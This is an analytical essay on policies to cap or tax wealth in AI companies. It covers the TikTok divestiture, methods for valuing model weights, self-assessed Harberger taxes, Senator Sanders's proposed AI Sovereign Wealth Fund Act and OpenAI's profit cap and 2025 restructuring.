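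Most tax lawyers saw the 2025 ruling as a win for Meta because it raised the price by only $1.5 billion. *Facebook Decision Enables IRS to Seek CWI Enforcement Against Meta* (Curtis, Avi-Yonah and Chamberlain, 2025) argues that the ruling could end up costing Meta more than it saved, because it opens the way to a much larger periodic adjustment.

Reopening a valuation works acceptably for a tax because a company can pay money years late, with interest. It works less well for a cap. If officials value a model at $900 million under a $1 billion cap and discover four years later that it was worth $10 billion, the developer has already had four years of the power the cap was meant to prevent, and the model may by then be nearly worthless.

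### TikTok and the 20% threshold

The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act of April 2024 gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok, but did not require anyone to value it. The Act treats an app as foreign-controlled if owners based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea together hold at least 20% of it, or if such owners direct it.

The law put pressure on ByteDance through American companies. An app store or hosting company that kept serving TikTok after the deadline risked a fine of up to $5,000 per user, or about $850 billion for 170 million users. This design is useful for a cap on a foreign owner because officials do not have to collect anything abroad. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline, and TikTok shut down in the United States for about half a day.

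Then President Trump took office and told the Justice Department not to enforce the law. The law allowed a single 90-day extension if a sale was already in progress. Trump paused enforcement for 75 days without a sale in progress, then prolonged the pause three times. A fifth order, in September 2025, approved a plan for the sale and added 120 days, moving the deadline to 23 January 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *TikTok US Deal Closes After Years Of Regulatory Uncertainty*. The sale closed on 22 January, 368 days after the law's original deadline. Congress had set a clear threshold and a ruinous penalty, but the result still depended on whether the president wanted to enforce the law.

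The buyers were the software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX, which together own 45% of the new American company, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the law's 20% threshold, as SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026) reports. Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors hold nearly a third, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), so ByteDance and its investors own about half of the business. The law adds investors' shares to ByteDance's only if the investors are based in one of the four listed countries, and several of the largest are American funds. An attribution rule that grouped a company with its main investors would have put ByteDance over the threshold.

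### The price and the algorithm

*TikTok Deal Finalized 2026* (Tokmakov, 2026) puts the deal's value at $14 billion. In April 2025, Wedbush Securities analyst Dan Ives estimated that TikTok's American business was worth $30 billion to $40 billion even without the recommendation algorithm that chooses which videos each user sees.

The low price probably reflects more than a forced sale with few approved buyers. ByteDance kept control of American advertising and online shopping, so the two figures may not cover the same businesses. Bloomberg reported during the negotiations that ByteDance would also collect a licence fee for the algorithm, which together with its share of profits would give it about half of the American profits. If so, the buyers paid $14 billion for a company that had to pay much of its income to the seller. An official using the price as a benchmark for other technology would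 need to know the licence terms.

ByteDance has needed the Chinese government's permission to transfer its algorithm since August 2020, when China added personalized recommendation technology to its list of restricted exports during an earlier American attempt to force a sale. The United States could make ByteDance give up shares in an American company, but China could veto a transfer of the technology that made the shares valuable. Licensing the algorithm instead of selling it let both governments claim success.

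Under its published terms, the joint venture retrains, tests and updates the algorithm on American users' data and keeps it in Oracle's cloud, so it has day-to-day control of its copy. But ByteDance designed the software, still owns the original and uses it in the rest of the world. The 2024 law forbids any continuing "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on the algorithm. A licence from ByteDance seems hard to reconcile with that ban, but the law lets the president decide whether a sale qualifies, and Trump decided that this one did.

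TikTok's algorithm is a trained model, so the sale is about as close as any government has come to forcing a transfer of model weights. The ownership shares were easy to verify to a tenth of a percentage point, but who controls the model is still a matter of opinion.

### What model weights are worth

A government that capped the value of the model weights a company may hold could value them by what the model cost to train, what a replacement would cost, or how much income the model is expected to bring in.

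Officials who value a model by its training cost must decide which costs to include, so the measure is less objective than it looks. The Chinese developer DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training its V3 model covers the rented chips for the final training run but leaves out earlier research and experiments. Training cost is also a poor measure of value, because a failed model can cost as much as a successful one and the figure stays the same after competitors have released better models.

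Replacement cost falls as training methods improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model that took $1 billion of computing to train could be matched for $125 million two years later, even if chips got no cheaper. If somebody publishes an equally good model, the replacement cost falls to the cost of downloading it.

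Valuing a model's weights by expected income requires the method from the Facebook case. Suppose a new model will earn $2.4 billion in its first year, and its income will then fall by 60% a year as better models appear. In the formula C/(r − g), the growth rate g is −60%. At a discount rate of 20%, which Goldman Sachs used for Facebook, the weights are worth 2.4/(0.2 + 0.6) = $3 billion. Two years later, the same calculation gives $480 million.

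If we also assume that the final training run cost $1 billion and all the research behind it cost another $3 billion, the model has the following values.

| Basis of valuation | At release | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Training run and research | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Replacement cost | $1 billion | $125 million |
| Expected income | $3 billion | $480 million |

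With a $2 billion cap, the developer is over the limit on two of the four measures at release and on only one after two years.

The choice of discount rate matters less when a model's income falls quickly. Moving from Facebook's rate to the IRS's raises the value by 43% when income grows forever at 3%, but by less than 7% for a model whose income falls by 60% a year. Such a model's value depends mostly on its first-year income and how fast that income declines. If income fell by only 30% a year, the weights in the example would be worth $4.8 billion instead of $3 billion.

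That speed is hard to predict, but it has been high. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens (word fragments) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. A model's value need not fall as fast as its price, because the developer can protect some of its profit by lowering its own costs. But in 2024 the owner of GPT-3.5's weights could not have charged close to the original price for the same work.

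A cap on weights alone would also require officials to value the weights separately from the rest of the company. A model's earnings also depend on chips, engineers, customers and a brand. Facebook attributed only $1.7 billion of the $6.3 billion to its technology and $4.1 billion to its relationships with users and advertisers. The judge rejected separate valuations, finding the assets so interrelated that it was more reliable to value them together.

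### Copies, licences and public release

Capping each person's share of model weights would avoid these valuations, but the cap needs a fixed total to measure shares against. A company has a fixed number of shares at any moment, so nobody else can hold one person's 20%, whereas a thousand people can each have a complete copy of the same model.

As TikTok's case suggests, officials would also have to decide when a changed copy is still the same model. A developer can change every number in a model's file by retraining it slightly. It can also use distillation, which trains a second model on the first one's answers and passes on much of its ability without copying any of the weights. A law that ordered a company to sell a model and delete its own copy would have to cover retrained and distilled versions too, or the company could rebuild most of what it had sold.

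Under a licence, a company can use a model it doesn't own. A company that has reached its cap could sell a model to a friendly firm and rent it back on exclusive terms, much as ByteDance reduced its ownership while remaining the supplier of the algorithm. The model's weights may also be stored by a cloud company that has no right to use them. A rule that counts whoever stores the weights would include the cloud company, while one based on legal ownership would miss the exclusive licensee. Counting everyone who can decide how the model is used would better serve the purpose of a cap, but officials would have to read the contracts to identify them.

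Nobody can count who holds a model's weights once the developer publishes them, as DeepSeek and Meta have done with several models, because anyone can download them and pass them on, and no register of holders exists. A developer might even publish a model to comply with a cap, since it would no longer own anything exclusive. That would spread the technology, but not the chips needed to run a large model for millions of users. Nobody could take back the published model if it turned out to be dangerous.

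### Letting the owner name the price

In the 1960s, the economist Arnold Harberger suggested that Latin American governments tax property on the value its owners declare, instead of an official valuation. The declarations would be public, and an owner would have to sell to anyone who offered 20% more than the declared value. Declaring too little would save tax but risk a forced sale at a low price. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl extended the idea to most kinds of private property in *Radical Markets* (2018), without the 20% margin and with a tax of around 7% a year.

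The model is worth $3 billion to its developer. Suppose the highest offer from a competitor in the coming year is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $5 billion. If the developer declares a value of V billion dollars, the chance that someone will pay it is 1 − V/5. With a 7% tax, the developer can expect these results.

| Declared value | Tax | Chance of a forced sale | Average gain or loss from a sale | Total |
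|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $70 million | 80% | −$1,600 million | −$1,670 million |
| $3 billion | $210 million | 40% | $0 | −$210 million |
| $3.83 billion | $268 million | 23.5% | +$194 million | −$74 million |
| $5 billion | $350 million | 0% | $0 | −$350 million |

The fourth column multiplies the chance of a sale by the difference between the declared price and the $3 billion the model is worth to its owner. Declaring $1 billion instead of $3 billion saves the owner $140 million in tax but loses an average of $1.6 billion from a possible sale. The owner does best by declaring $3.83 billion, somewhat above the true value, because a competitor might pay it.

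The best declaration in this example is 4 − 2.5t billion dollars, where t is the tax rate. It equals the true value only when the tax is 40%, which is also the chance that someone would pay $3 billion. Posner and Weyl accept some overstatement in return for a lower rate, because a 40% yearly tax would discourage people from building anything valuable. For a value cap, moderate overstatement matters much less than the far larger understatements that Norway's book values allow.

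Self-assessment could make a cap partly self-enforcing. Under a $1 billion limit, the developer of a model worth $3 billion could declare at most $1 billion for it, and a competitor would probably buy it at that price. But the buyer would face the same limit and have to offer the model for $1 billion too. Shares can be spread among several owners until each is below the cap, but a single set of weights could keep changing hands at a third of its value, and no owner would have much reason to improve it.

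The mechanism also depends on the seller losing what it sells. If the developer can secretly keep a copy worth $1 billion to it, it loses only $2 billion by selling, and its best declaration falls from $3.83 billion to $3.33 billion. Buyers who suspect that the developer has kept a copy will offer less, which lowers its best declaration further. Even an honest seller keeps its engineers and training methods, and may be able to build a replacement for less than the sale price.

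The larger difficulty is that the owner must sell to anyone who pays the declared price. A hostile government could obtain a dangerous model through a front company, and a refund would not bring back the copies. In January 2025 the United States issued a rule requiring export licences for the weights of the most capable unpublished models, then dropped it in May before companies had to comply. A self-assessed cap would need export controls at least that strict, along with checks on domestic buyers.

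Each check removes bidders, though, and the threat of a purchase keeps declarations honest. Only a handful of companies have the chips and staff to make full use of a leading model. If officials approved four of them and the four quietly agreed not to buy from one another, each could declare its model to be worth almost nothing. A public fund could act as a standing bidder, but it would need its own estimate of the weights' value.

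## The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

A government that takes a fixed fraction of a company's shares does not need to know what the company is worth. In June 2026 U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, introduced a bill that takes this approach, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It would make each large AI company issue enough new shares for the federal government to own half of the company. A public fund would hold the shares, vote them, and pay out 5% of their value each year. The fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

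The idea came from *Sharing the Algorithm*, in which law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz proposed a one-time tax on AI companies, payable in shares, partly to compensate the public for the writing and images that developers had used without permission to train their models. The professors left the rate open and did not envision a controlling stake, so the bill goes further than their proposal.

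### Which companies would owe the tax

The bill covers any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI. Four kinds of business count as AI: data centres, the chips and other hardware inside them, advanced robotics, and models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training at that scale would take 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips about a month. The Treasury would adjust the model threshold every year as training methods improve. The threshold would fall to an eighth of its starting level in two years if methods improved at the pace Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured.

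A business qualifies if its activities are merely "related to" one of the four, so a company that builds data centres or makes networking equipment could owe half its shares. Axios expects the tax to reach Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX (*Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan*).

Companies that also have non-AI businesses would have to separate them from AI within 90 days, and the tax would then apply only to the AI company. That is little time, since ByteDance took 21 months to sell TikTok's American business. Axios also doubts that a large technology company can tell its AI business from the rest. Google's search engine, for example, answers many questions with an AI model.

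The bill has a drafting gap for companies that miss the deadline. It taxes the "separated entity", which does not exist yet, while another clause rules out any tax until the separation is complete. The bill also forbids any entity with a non-AI business to "hold" an AI company, without defining the word. If "hold" means owning any shares, Amazon would have to sell its stake in Anthropic.

### How the share issue works

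Suppose an AI company has 100 shares and is worth $1 trillion. It issues 100 new shares to the Treasury, which then owns half of the 200.

| Owner | Shares | Before the tax | After the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 20 | 20%, or $200 billion | 10%, or $100 billion |
| Early investor | 10 | 10%, or $100 billion | 5%, or $50 billion |
| Other private owners | 70 | 70%, or $700 billion | 35%, or $350 billion |
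| Treasury | 0, then 100 | 0% | 50%, or $500 billion |

Nobody has to value the company, because the Treasury receives 100 shares whatever they are worth. Officials also do not have to identify the existing owners, because the new shares dilute all of them equally, including those who hold shares through trusts or shell companies.

The company must issue the new shares in the same proportions as its existing classes. If it has super-voting shares, the Treasury gets as many of them as all the private owners hold together. A founder's share of the votes would therefore fall from 61% to 30.5%, and the other private owners' share from 39% to 19.5%. This rule doesn't require a presumption about how much of the company a founder's votes represent, which California's drafters had to make.

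The tax transfers wealth but does not cap it. The founder in the example is still twice as rich as the early investor, has $100 billion, and may buy more shares the next day. If the company's value grows tenfold, the founder will have $1 trillion. Enforcing a $1 billion cap would still require a price for the shares, even if the founder paid in shares.

The tax would take the same percentage from small investors as from founders. Axios raises this problem for people whose pensions include AI stocks. The bill's supporters expect the fund to pay every American a little over $1,000 a year at first. If those payments continued forever, they would be worth about $20,000 today at a 5% discount rate, so savers with less than $40,000 in AI shares would come out ahead. That group probably includes most Americans.

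### Finding the money for a 5% payout

The fund's holdings must be valued once spending starts, because the bill authorizes Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average month-end value each year, minus running costs. Listed shares count at their market price. For unlisted shares, the Treasury secretary can use the latest transaction, an appraisal or another reasonable method, and must revalue them at least once a year.

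Valuation errors do less harm under the Act than under a cap. If the secretary values a $50 billion holding at $100 billion, the payout is $5 billion instead of $2.5 billion, but nobody wrongly loses a company. The secretary would have a political reason to set valuations high, though, because higher valuations allow larger payments to voters.

Raising the cash is the harder problem. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, and most AI companies pay little or nothing in dividends. To supply the whole amount through dividends, they would have to pay out $700 billion a year, because private owners would receive the other half.

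Selling shares would raise the money but reduce the government's votes. If the fund sold 5% of its holdings every year, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to 30% within a decade. Bearer-Friend and Polcz nevertheless write in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that the fund could sell shares regularly without diluting its influence. The bill says only that no payout "shall require" a sale, which may leave the fund free to choose one, though Axios reads the bill as prohibiting sales.

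The tax scholar Avi-Yonah (2026) warns in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* that such sales might eventually leave no revenue. That is too pessimistic if the remaining shares rise in value by more than 5% a year, because the fund would then become richer as its influence declined. The fund could also borrow against its shares, as Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggested in their original article, but it would then owe interest whether or not the shares rose.

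### The tax on later share issues

The bill also taxes each later share issue, because a company could easily undo a one-time tax by issuing more shares to its founder. For every new share that goes to an investor or employee, the Treasury receives one free, so its stake stays at 50%.

This rule makes it much more expensive to raise money by selling shares. Suppose a company worth W sells shares for an amount I to pay for a project worth V. The new investors need a fraction f of the enlarged company, where I = f(W + V). The Treasury owns half, so the earlier private owners have

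(½ − f)(W + V) = ½W + ½V − I.

They had ½W before, so they gain only if V is more than twice I. A $10 billion project that will be worth $15 billion is a good investment, but the earlier owners would probably turn it down because they would lose $2.5 billion on it while the Treasury gained $7.5 billion.

The company could borrow the $10 billion instead. The project would then add $5 billion to the company's value, and the private owners and the Treasury would gain $2.5 billion each. Reinvesting profits would have the same effect. The tax would therefore do little harm to an established company with large profits, and much more to a young one that depends on selling shares. Start-up investors who thought a company would one day cross the $200 million line would also need its expected value to double before they broke even.

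Congress could reduce the damage by exempting shares that outside investors buy at a fair price. The Treasury's percentage would fall, but its stake would not lose value. But for a private company, officials would have to check whether the price was fair, and the bill's main advantage is that it avoids such checks.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that investors would put less money into AI and that public representatives might delay some projects, but they consider both drawbacks small compared with the harm AI is already doing. In *An End to AI Competition?*, the center-right American Action Forum expects the bill to slow innovation and deprive consumers of new products. The size of the effect is unknown, but the arithmetic of later share issues supports the critics.

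### Ways around the tax

The tax would take effect 90 days after the bill became law, and the bill has no rule to stop companies from paying out their cash before then. A company with $50 billion in cash could pay it all to its private owners as a dividend, and the Treasury would then receive half of a company worth $50 billion less.

A company could also avoid the tax by giving investors contractual rights instead of shares, because the bill taxes only "equity interests", which for a corporation means stock. Amazon's convertible notes in Anthropic, for example, would not count at first. Once they converted into shares, Anthropic would have to issue the same number of shares to the Treasury, so the notes would only postpone the tax.

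An investor who never converts can avoid it. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year, and its owners swap most of their shares for contracts that pay them the first $8 billion. The Treasury would own half of the company, but only $2 billion would be left for shareholders, so its part of the profits would fall from $5 billion to $1 billion. American courts sometimes treat such contracts as stock if they behave like stock, and the Treasury could write rules against them, but officials would have to examine them one by one. The contracts would also protect only the owners' money, since the Treasury would still have half of the votes.

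Companies can control their receipts more easily than their share counts. A company can't avoid the tax by dividing its sales among subsidiaries, because the bill adds up the receipts of businesses under common control, but it can stop selling. If a company has a market value of $10 billion and AI receipts of $199 million, another $2 million in sales would cost its owners half the company. A laboratory that develops a powerful model without selling anything owes no tax. In April 2025, investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, at $32 billion before it had a product.

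The bill makes large business customers report what they buy and from whom, to catch companies that hide their receipts. An accompanying summary, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, gives the threshold as $25 million in purchases, but the bill ties it to a figure in the tax code that rises with inflation. Consumers would report nothing. A company could therefore take in $200 million a year from about 830,000 subscribers paying $20 a month without appearing in any customer's report, though a company that popular would be hard to overlook.

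The penalty for issuing too few shares is severe, and it can also be calculated without valuing the company. A company that owed 100 shares but issued only 99 would have to issue the missing share and, on a literal reading, 51 more, which would leave the Treasury owning 60% of the company. The penalty for failing to file a return would be $1 million, which is trivial for companies of this size.

#### Foreign companies and relocation

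The bill applies to "any corporation", with no exception for foreign ones. Taken literally, it would make Taiwan's largest chipmaker, TSMC, give the US Treasury half its shares. The bill forces companies to issue the shares by overriding their charters, but Congress can't override the charter of a company incorporated under Taiwanese law. The United States could more easily tax an American subsidiary. The foreign parent could respond by keeping the valuable technology and charging the subsidiary high licence fees, which would leave the Treasury with half of a company that does little more than sell the parent's products. Officials would then have to argue about the right fee, much as the IRS did with Facebook.

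The bill would make it harder for AI companies to stop counting as American by moving abroad. Under current law, a company that moves its headquarters abroad through a merger still counts as American if its old shareholders own at least 80% of the new company. For AI companies, the bill would lower that threshold to just over half. Even if the old shareholders own less than that, the new company would count as American if its executives run it mainly from the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income is there. Neither test would apply if the company has substantial business in its new home country.

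These rules apply to existing American companies that move, but founders could still start their next company in another country and hire their old engineers. Moving the original company would achieve little once the Treasury had its shares, because the government would still own half of it.

### The state as the largest shareholder

A seven-member commission would manage the fund. The president would choose the members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would have to confirm them. They would serve five-year terms, and no more than four could belong to the same party. They could not own shares in an AI company or work for one within five years of leaving.

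The commission would put as many directors on each company's board as its votes allowed. With exactly half of the votes, it could block any decision that needed a majority, and it would often control the outcome because many small shareholders don't vote. In the example of the founder with 30.5%, the commission would have 55% of the votes cast if half of the other private votes went unused.

Its directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this conflicted with shareholders' interests. Nobody could sue them for doing so.

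The American Action Forum objects that one owner would then have directors at every large AI company. Competition law generally forbids one person to sit on the boards of two rivals, because the rivals might stop competing. Suppose a developer could cut its prices and earn another $100 million while costing its main rival $150 million, and the fund owns half of each company. The developer's private owners would gain $50 million and want the price cut. The fund would lose $25 million across its two stakes, and if it blocked the cut, customers would keep paying the higher price. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating rivals, but the Forum asks how anyone could enforce this when every government director has the same instructions.

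The bill would also concentrate power in the commission, which would have half the votes in every large developer, chipmaker and data-centre company the government could reach. By comparison, a founder with 61% of the votes controls one company. A law that limited every owner to 20% of an AI company would prohibit the fund from holding these stakes.

Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, point out that the government already regulates AI companies and buys from them. If it also owned shares in them, it might enforce rules against them less strictly or favor them in contracts. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government labeled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to change its product. With half the votes, the government could have pressed for the change from inside the company.

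Supporters answer that the commission would be independent. Bearer-Friend and Polcz compare it to the Federal Reserve, and the bill would require it to publish its votes every quarter. The president could dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. But the commission would be less independent than the comparison suggests. The protection against dismissal may not last, because the Supreme Court has struck down similar limits on the president's power at other agencies, and four commissioners from one party would be a majority of the seven.

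Avi-Yonah would rather have the government take a "golden share", a special share with power over certain decisions but little or no claim on profits. Britain used golden shares when it privatized public utilities, and the United States has one in US Steel. A golden share would let the government block a dangerous decision without owning half the company. It would require no valuation, but it also wouldn't reduce anyone's private wealth.

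### Tax or taking

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. The law professor Ilya Somin argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) that seizing half of a company's stock plainly breaks this rule, whatever Congress calls it. If the label were enough, the government could take over a house by calling the right to use the land a tax payment. If Somin is right, the government would have to pay about $7 trillion for shares worth the same amount, which would defeat the bill's purpose.

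Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that Congress may tax without paying compensation, and that nothing in the Constitution limits taxes to cash. In 1929 the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax that oyster packers paid in shells, which the state used to rebuild oyster beds. Bearer-Friend's *Tax Without Cash* gives other American examples of noncash payment, including a used flatbed truck for federal income tax and a few hours a month answering phones at city hall for local property tax. The two professors also argue that issuing new shares dilutes the old ones without confiscating them.

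The dilution argument is weak, because a shareholder loses half of the value either way. Bearer-Friend and Polcz have a better argument. Courts have distinguished interchangeable assets, such as money, from specific ones, such as a particular house, and demanding a specific asset looks like a taking rather than a tax. Listed shares are close to money, so demanding them looks more like a tax, although Bearer-Friend and Polcz acknowledge that no court has tested this. Shares in a private AI company are much harder to call interchangeable, so the bill may be most vulnerable in court when it is applied to the companies that are hardest to value.

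The bill also faces a constitutional problem. Congress must divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, and a flat 50% tax on companies concentrated in California could not meet that requirement. The bill labels the tax an excise, which is exempt from this rule. But Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that its economic effect is closer to that of a property tax, and the courts might well treat it as one.

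### Other plans for public ownership

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a milder version in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Companies above a certain size would give 2.5% of their market value to a national fund each year, payable in shares, and the fund would distribute money and shares to every adult citizen. If the fund kept all the shares, the public would own half of each company after about 27 years. Giving shares to citizens avoids one dominant public owner, but millions of small shareholders have little influence over a company, so Bearer-Friend and Polcz preferred a fund.

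In *A Wealth Tax on Corporations' Stock* (2022), Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, economists who also worked on the wealth taxes in California and France, proposed a much lower rate for many more companies. Companies in the G20 countries would pay 0.2% of the value of their stock each year, in cash or new shares. Even if a company always paid in shares, governments would need almost 350 years to own half of it, so the tax would raise steady revenue but would not give the public control of companies within a lifetime.

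Dean Baker, another economist, suggested replacing the 21% corporate income tax with a 21% government shareholding. The logic, Avi-Yonah explains, is that the government already shares in profits through the tax and in losses through the deductions it allows. A company that gave the government ordinary shares could not pay the government less by reporting lower profits to the IRS than to its investors.

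Two AI developers have also endorsed public funds in general terms. The findings in Sanders's bill quote OpenAI's proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and Anthropic's idea of a fund to "shape the sector's behavior and distribute AI-derived wealth more equitably." Neither company proposed handing over half of its shares. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) report in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* that OpenAI is considering voluntarily giving the government a 5% stake. They expect such deals to give the public money but no votes, and they suspect that companies would want weaker regulation in return.

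The Trump administration has already bought into individual companies. It made 30 such deals worth $27 billion between January 2025 and July 2026, including stakes in Intel and US Steel, according to *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026). In May 2026 it also announced $2 billion of stakes in nine quantum-computing companies, according to Avi-Yonah. Trump ordered plans for a national wealth fund in February 2025, but the Cato Institute's Tad DeHaven says that no formal fund exists and that an executive order cannot create one (quoted in Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*).

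These purchases avoid the taking problem because the companies agree to them. Huddleston and DeHaven doubt that the agreement is entirely free when the buyer also awards contracts and enforces regulations. They add that Congress has not clearly given the administration general authority to buy the stakes. Sanders's bill would at least set the same public terms for every company, but its fund would be about 260 times as large as the administration's deals.

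### Prospects in the new Congress

The bill has not become law and will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which Sanders would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Sanders is due to chair the Senate's health, education and labor committee, according to Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. As chair, he could call AI executives to testify about lost jobs, but tax bills go through the Senate Finance Committee.

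Gioino reports that Sanders plans in January to bring back his separate bill to ban superintelligence, but mentions no such plan for the wealth fund. Democrats also disagree about how far to go in regulating AI. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split in June between members who wanted a compromise with Republicans and others who wanted sweeping rules.

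Even a united Democratic party would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to enact the bill. Trump likes the idea of public stakes in AI companies, but his administration has pursued voluntary ones. A small negotiated stake therefore seems much more likely before 2029 than a compulsory 50% stake.

Public opinion is more favorable. Schena cites a June 2026 survey in which about seven in ten Americans supported transferring half of AI companies' stock to a public fund. That support has not yet faced a campaign like the one against Proposition 40. With $7 trillion at stake, the companies' owners would have far more reason to pay for one than California's billionaires did.

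## OpenAI's profit cap and founder-controlled AI companies

Sanders's bill would give the government both money and votes through the same shares. AI companies often separate the two. OpenAI limited its investors' gains in 2019 while leaving a nonprofit board in control, and it removed the limit in October 2025. The founders of Meta and Alphabet control their companies without owning most of the stock.

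### A limit of 100 times the investment

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and it thought success might make its owners extraordinarily rich. Sam Altman said in 2020 that OpenAI might capture nearly all future value, which he called "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have," according to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*.

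OpenAI's solution was a partnership controlled by the nonprofit. Each investor agreed in advance to a maximum return, and the nonprofit would receive anything above it (OpenAI, 2019). The maximum for the first round was 100 times the investment. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, whose return would be capped at $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits eventually came to $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $4 billion.

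Nobody had to value OpenAI to apply this rule, because it limited money paid out, which an accountant could add up. California's deferral accounts would similarly have deferred tax until a dividend or a sale. But OpenAI's rule limited the gain on each investment, not anyone's wealth, so someone who put in $1 billion on the same terms could have taken out $100 billion.

The multiple was high because early investors were likely to lose everything. If a company has a probability p of succeeding and pays nothing when it fails, investors need to get back 1/p times their money when it succeeds to break even on average. With a cap of 100, they can break even on a company with a 1% chance of success, while a cap of five requires at least a 20% chance. OpenAI therefore expected to offer lower multiples as it made progress.

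According to a short online note, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, Altman was describing the cap as "single digits now" by 2021, apparently for new investors. The note also cites press reports from 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged this. A cap that grows at that rate doubles in under four years and is 38 times its original size after 20. An investor below the cap would never reach it if their stake grew more slowly than 20% a year.

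### The October 2025 restructuring

OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary stock on 28 October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

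Whether the nonprofit gained or lost depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, cites the columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the old caps totaled about $272 billion. Suppose OpenAI pays its owners V billion dollars over its lifetime, and that under the old rules investors would have received the first $272 billion. The nonprofit would then have received V − 272 billion dollars. With 26% of the stock it gets 0.26V billion, which is more only if V is below about 368.

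| Total paid to owners | Nonprofit under the old caps | Nonprofit with 26%, before the warrant |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $28 billion | $78 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.73 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

Mowshowitz estimates the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion. Using Levine's total, the loss would be only $98 billion if the company were certain to pay out $500 billion. But if the $500 billion valuation reflected a 10% chance of $5 trillion and a 90% chance of nothing, the nonprofit's old claim would have been worth $473 billion on average, and the loss would be $343 billion. Mowshowitz's estimate therefore fits a company whose value comes mostly from a small chance of enormous profits. He also thinks Levine's total was too low, and a higher total would make the loss smaller.

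OpenAI created the valuation problem that the cap had avoided when it removed the cap, because somebody had to decide how much stock the nonprofit should get for giving up its right to every dollar above the limit. Delaware's attorney general hired the investment bank Moelis to analyze the deal. California's attorney general relied on OpenAI's assurance that the terms were financially fair to the nonprofit.

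### The conditions on control

The nonprofit gave up most of its claim to very large profits but kept its formal control. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), its board alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them, as long as the nonprofit holds a special class of shares. The company also needs the nonprofit's written consent to change its mission, sell its main assets or, except in acquisitions, create other shares that can vote for directors. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the release of a model. On safety questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The state gets at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control.

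Delaware obtained much the same commitments. It also required that, within a year, the nonprofit have at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Neither state limited what investors could earn.

At the closing, every director of the nonprofit also sat on the company's board except Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company.

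In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman, then reinstated him within five days after nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they could not run the company without its staff. Mowshowitz is scathing about the financial terms but considers the new control provisions about as good as anyone could have hoped for after Altman's reinstatement.

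### Why the cap did not last

To explain the change, Altman said in a letter to employees that OpenAI (2025) published that the cap had suited a world where one company might dominate advanced AI, but several strong companies now existed. He also said OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars for computing and might eventually need trillions.

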